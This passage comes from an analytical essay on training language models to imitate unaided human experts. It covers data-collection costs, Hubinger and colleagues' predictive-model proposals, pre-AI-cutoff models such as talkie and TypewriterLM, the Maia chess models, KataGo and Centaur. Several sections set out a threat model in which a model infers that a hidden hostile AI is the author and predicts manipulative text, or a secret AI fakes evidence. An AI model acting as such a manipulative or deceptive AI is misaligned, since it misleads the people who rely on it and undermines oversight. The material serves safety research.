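| Pay if only 60% of attempts are usable | $13 million | $267 million |

The last row uses roughly the share of attempts that METR kept. This may be too pessimistic, since METR left out some attempts for reasons that would not apply here, but it may be too optimistic for long tasks, where people fail more often. Keeping the failures would save money and give a truer picture of what people do. However, METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so they could move on to another task, and a model trained on such attempts would learn to give up early.

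The shorter set is cheap for any large AI company. The longer one is expensive, but companies that spend billions on computing could pay for it if they thought the data was worth it. Money is therefore the least restrictive of the three limits, at least for a single dataset. DAgger-style corrections would add to the cost, since the experts would have to return each time the model changed.

Time is a tighter limit for the longer tasks. The developer needs 1,000 experts who will give up AI for most of a year, but METR had trouble finding people who would give it up for half of their tasks. Higher pay would attract some experts, but probably not a typical group, because those most willing to spend 40 weeks without AI may be the ones who never found it useful.

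Checking that experts work without AI is the tightest limit, because supervisors can't watch them overnight during long tasks. One supervisor at $40 an hour for every ten experts adds only 4% to the pay, or $320,000 for the eight-hour tasks. A developer could do that today and collect 10,000 pieces of skilled work that are unaided in the ordinary sense. But a 160-hour task takes four weeks, and the expert goes home every evening. Someone who gets stuck could ask a chatbot that night and return with the answer the next morning, and the room's recordings would show nothing wrong. The developer could divide the month into pieces that people finish before they leave, but much of the work would be hard to divide, as it was in Ought's relay. The result would also be a set of one-day tasks rather than the month-long project that the developer wanted to copy.

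## Whether a model can be kept to predicting humans, not machines

A developer who can't check that an expert worked for four weeks without AI could instead ask a model to predict what the expert would produce without it. Hubinger and colleagues find this the most promising use of predictive models, and it doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. But the model must keep predicting people, and a model trained on a lot of machine-written text may treat a request for excellent work as evidence that a machine wrote the work.

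### Asking for work from a world without AI

The context can change which author a model predicts without changing the model's knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with general remarks about why no single solution exists, which is what most articles with that title would contain. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model produced text that claimed a full solution and started to outline one. They point out that the model was only predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

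They propose choosing the context much more carefully. The developer might supply evidence that a capable team has started a project, then ask the model to predict the report the team would write a year into it. To do this, the model has to work out what the team would have done during that year.

The context can contain only things that somebody could observe, such as a web page or a video. A developer can show the model a news story about every chip factory closing, but can't make the closures true in the scenario. The model might instead treat the story as a hoax and predict what would follow from that.

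### Guessing the author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their main worry with chess. An exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. A model that has learned this will predict a computer's moves when asked for an extremely strong recent game, even if humans played most of the games in its training data.

They also give an example from another version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote a short article about the future of AI and named the author at the end as "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the beginning instead, it answered "Sophia". The model may have picked up signs of machine writing in its own text, or a line naming the author at the end may itself be more common in machine-written articles. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the model, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, and the researchers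 got different outputs when they tried again later. The example is an early illustration of the problem but is little evidence of how often it happens.

The inference itself is ordinary probability. Let *M* mean that a machine wrote the text and *H* that a person did. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{excellent})}{P(H \mid \text{excellent})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{excellent} \mid M)}{P(\text{excellent} \mid H)}$$

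Suppose 20% of texts of some kind are machine-written, and a machine's text is 50 times as likely to be excellent as a person's. Asking for an excellent text then raises the odds of a machine author from 0.25 to 12.5, a probability of about 93%. If the context includes an early date that the model treats as accurate, the starting share might fall to 0.1%, and asking for excellence would raise the probability to only about 5%.

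The table adds two less favourable cases. All the numbers are illustrative, and estimates of the real share of machine-written text online vary widely.

| Context | Machine share before asking for quality | How much likelier the quality is from a machine | Probability of a machine author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 20% | 50 times | 93% |
| Trusted early date | 0.1% | 50 times | 5% |
| Trusted early date, far more ambitious request | 0.1% | 5,000 times | 83% |
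| Early date, but one label in 20 is wrong | 1.1% | 50 times | 36% |

In the last row, 20% of the wrongly dated texts are machine-written, the same share as among undated texts. A few wrong dates undo much of the benefit, because asking for high-quality text selects for machine-written texts with early dates.

A language model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, because training rewards it for continuing a text as the most likely authors would, which has a similar effect. Today's models would usually produce an answer that reads like a chatbot's, which fails to imitate a person but is seldom dangerous.

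Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about requests for work that people could not plausibly have done. The most likely author of such work might be a powerful AI with aims of its own, in which case the model would predict whatever that AI would write to manipulate its readers. The training text needn't contain real examples, as long as the model can infer that such an AI could exist. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe does not apply, because it covers only models that are imitating people. It is unknown how likely a real model is to make this inference. It would have to assign a higher probability to a hidden hostile AI than to an unusually gifted research team, a joke or a piece of fiction.

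### Labels, short horizons and imagined disasters

Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies and find problems with nearly all of them. The most practical is to label every training text with its true date and web address, so that the developer can later ask the model for text from a particular date and site. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to use such labels. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of what language models know about the periods they analyse, cites a 2022 finding by Dhingra and colleagues that timestamps in training improved recall of facts that change over time.

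The label helps only if the model treats it as accurate. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to never training on false labels, though they think false labels are probably fine after training. GPT-3.5, which was not trained this way, used dates inconsistently. It often judged newspaper excerpts to be fake if they were dated after 2022, but it could judge an article fake when dated 2050 and real when dated 2100. It also judged a report of snow in New York in July to be real.

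Another remedy is to predict only the near future, before anyone is likely to have built a powerful AI. But people rarely make great discoveries in a few weeks, so asking for one makes a machine author more likely again. The developer could instead ask for many small contributions that people might plausibly make in that time. The developer would have to keep these contributions separate. Feeding the first year's predicted research back in as the starting point for the second would make a year of work seem to appear overnight, which is even less plausible than the original request. Running the model many times also raises the overall risk. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of including at least one.

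Keeping a model to predicting humans conflicts with iterated amplification, which trains each model on answers that people wrote with the previous model's help. Hubinger and colleagues note that such training gives a predictor direct evidence that machines produce the text it is predicting, and they are generally pessimistic about combining the two methods. Approximating the tree of people in HCH may therefore require a differently trained model than predicting people who work without AI.

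The most elaborate remedy is to describe a world where something has delayed AI. Examples include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, and a nuclear war that enough AI safety researchers survive to continue their work. The scenario can be undesirable, as long as it is fairly plausible to the model and bad for AI development.

However, a powerful AI could already exist in secret and fake the evidence. Suppose the model gives this a probability of one in 1,000 and predicts that such an AI would certainly produce whatever the developer puts in the context. If the same context has a one-in-10,000 chance of arising honestly, the secret AI is about ten times as likely as the honest explanation, with a probability of 91%. Adding more disasters makes the honest explanation even less likely. The people in the scenario might also notice how strange their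 world is, decide that they are in a simulation, and stop behaving as real researchers would.

If even a little machine-written text remains in the corpus after an attempt to delete it, the rule "never predict a machine" no longer fits the training data. No existing detector could remove all of it from a modern corpus.

The remaining advice is to ask the model for less. The developer can prepare a series of increasingly ambitious contexts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. More ambitious contexts would then add risk without improving the results. Hubinger and colleagues put the upper limit at roughly what the best group of people could achieve in ideal conditions over about five years. That would still be extremely valuable, but the limit depends on the labels and scenarios working. Asking for fairly ordinary work with a reliable early date seems much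 safer than asking for brilliant work with an invented catastrophe.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by training only on text from before machines could write. Hubinger and colleagues considered this but objected that it throws away useful data. Researchers in finance and history have since built such models for a different reason. A model can't be said to forecast a past event if its training data already describes that event.

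*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and surveys similar projects. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cut-off years from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Other projects use much earlier cut-offs. The largest with published results is talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on a 54-billion-token collection drawn almost entirely from Harvard Library's books.

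Luo and colleagues compared both with two modern models on easy school science questions.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

The old-text models are weak for their size, partly because some test questions are anachronistic. A model trained on text up to 1930, for example, can't know later science. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computing, and removing the anachronistic questions roughly halved talkie's disadvantage. Poor transcription of old pages accounts for some of the rest. For the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave, and simple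 cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription models were more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on old text could write Python, a programming language created decades after the models' cut-off. Given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small number of problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. This is modest evidence that such a model can work on a subject that none of the people who wrote its training text knew.

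Keeping later text out was difficult. Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal. The library had dated every volume by the first year of the series, so later volumes passed the filter. This is the wrong-label problem from the table of probabilities, and it occurred even though librarians had catalogued the collection.

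Measured leakage was low. Under the stricter of two marking schemes, TypewriterLM recalled 0.1% of events after its cut-off. But it recalled only 6.2% of events before 1913, which it should have been able to recall, so the test would miss most leaked information. Talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and, under the looser scheme, 0.9% of later ones.

The researchers reintroduced machine influence when they turned these models into assistants. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. However, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. The researchers hope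 to use their own old-text models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, building each answer from a passage published before 1913. A program rejected any answer containing words that were not in the passage, except for a short list of common function words. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote most of the remaining questions, giving 287,860 pairs after filtering. In a comparison judged by another AI, the version trained on the first 1,000 examples won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a smaller old-text model trained on unrestricted machine-written answers. So a developer can give a model some ability to follow instructions while keeping modern vocabulary out of its answers, although neither version could do difficult work.

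*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies a cut-off of 2000 by checking whether somebody could have produced a conversation using only knowledge available before then. That suits research on forecasting, but it wouldn't be enough for imitating unaided people. A chatbot's explanation of long division would pass the test because it contains nothing that was unknown in 1999.

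A 1930 cut-off is earlier than this proposal needs. A 2021 cut-off would exclude almost all chatbot prose and still leave a huge amount of web text. Luo and colleagues report that model families with yearly cut-offs after 2000 have used about 100 billion tokens per year and reached at most 4 billion parameters, so the published attempts are far smaller than a leading training run. A much larger attempt looks feasible. The developer would have to check the dates carefully, because *Reading or Remembering?* cites evidence that a model's effective cut-off often differs from the reported one.

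A model trained only on text from before 2022 could still assign some probability to a machine author, because that text includes plenty of research and fiction about AI, but the probability should be low. Its greater weakness is that it has no information about anything after 2021. To get a review of a 2026 paper, the developer has to supply five years of background, which will probably mention chatbots.

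### Chess players by rating, Go players by year

Board games let a developer test imitation against millions of recorded human decisions, each labeled with the player's strength. The Maia project began with nine chess models, each for a different level of player. According to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia*, each model learned from 12 million online games. They used the network design of AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, but predicted the human's next move instead of the best one and didn't search ahead.

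*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that its nine Maia models matched human chess moves between 46% and just over 52% of the time, while conventional engines matched at most 46%. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, so the models had learned how mistakes differ between levels as well as how to play decent chess. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine models with one, trained on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions.

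*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which scored 57.1% on a test of predicting human moves in 884,049 positions. Maia-2 scored 52.0% on the same test, and GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7%. Maia-3's wrong predictions may still be moves that a human would play, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. Even a perfect model of the population would therefore miss many individual choices, and nobody knows exactly how high it would score.

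How accurately a model can predict people depends on what information it is given. *Otter* (2026) raised accuracy from 47.61% to 55.23% by giving a model the clock and the history of the game as well as the position. Maia-3 uses recent positions but not the clock, and its training data leaves out moves made in time trouble. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which does use the clock, beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were almost out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Chess servers record this timing automatically, but an archive of legal contracts doesn't show which ones a lawyer finished late at night.

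Imitating one particular person is harder than imitating players of a given strength. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on an individual improved accuracy by four to five points, but only with at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000, the general model was often better. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found an average gain of just 0.5% from fine-tuning Maia-2 on individual players. A newer method needs only about 20 games from the person because it starts from similar players, but finding them takes records of thousands of people doing comparable tasks, which hardly any profession has. This is discouraging for HCH, which needs good copies of one chosen person.

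Maia can also be asked to play better than any human. Monroe and colleagues represent each player's rating as a point between a weak setting at 0 and an "engine-level" setting at 5000. The strongest people are at about 3000. If a user entered 4000, the network would still choose a move, but its training data includes no games by people that strong.

The open-source Go program KataGo has a working version of the date label. Its human-trained network, released in 2024, predicts moves for players of different ranks, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* explains that users can also set it to predict professional games from a particular year. The years go back to 1800, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*. A user who wanted play free of AI influence could choose 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The setting works because Go records have reliable dates and the model was trained on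 many games from different periods. The setting can't show how a professional from 2015 would respond to an opening that nobody had played by then.

KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* likens the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", meaning without calculating ahead. The predictions are therefore less accurate for the best players, who calculate a great deal. Maia-3 has a similar limitation because it trains on blitz, where players have only a few minutes for the whole game. Both systems are good evidence that a model can imitate quick human judgement in a fixed set of situations, but neither has to reproduce a week of analysis.

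### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur extends this kind of imitation to many tasks. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of results from psychology experiments written out as text. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, an average of roughly 170 choices per person. Most of these were presumably quick decisions between a few options.

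Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Its developers compared the tests to a "cognitive decathlon", an earlier proposal to judge competing theories of the mind by their total performance across ten experiments. *Centaur* (2024) claims that the model won the equivalent of sixteen such decathlons.

The critics mostly accept Centaur's predictions but reject the developers' interpretation of them. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the developers toned down their claim of a unified model of cognition when their paper appeared in *Nature*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing people's decisions shows that a model works the way a mind does.

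Even a developer who only wants human-like outputs has reason to care whether the model copies the human process when the task changes, though imitation learning never promised that it would. A psychologist's model that correctly describes how people weigh risk should also apply to a new gamble. Centaur's success on experiments like those in Psych-101 gives much weaker grounds for trusting it on a task such as an afternoon-long negotiation, where each choice depends on dozens of earlier ones.

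It is also easy to keep the model predicting people in these experiments, because the format indicates that a participant is about to choose and the prompt doesn't require an exceptionally good choice. A request to design a new drug calls for an exceptionally good answer and doesn't indicate that a person will write it.

### When the model reads its own work

Long tasks are also harder because a language model's input includes everything it has written so far. Hubinger and colleagues think a model may be better at recognising machine text than at avoiding it, since many things are easier to check than to produce. They expect developers to deal with the crudest version of the problem, in which a model predicts its own output and so treats anything it writes as correct, because such a model would be useless. They are less confident about the version in which the model infers that some AI is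 the author and continues writing as that AI.

Evidence that the author is a machine could build up slowly as the model writes. Suppose the chance of a machine author starts at 0.1% because of a trusted early date, and a machine would be 1.2 times as likely as a person to write each paragraph the model produces. The chance is only 0.6% after ten paragraphs, but 19% after 30 and 90% after 50. Real paragraphs aren't independent pieces of evidence, so the change might be slower or stop, but a model that passes for human over a page could still drift towards a machine's way of working in a long report.

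Maia largely avoids this because its opponent makes half the moves and the rules limit which positions can arise. A developer could do something similar for written work by having a person revise the draft every few pages, which would replace some of the model's patterns with human ones. That person would have to work without AI throughout the project.
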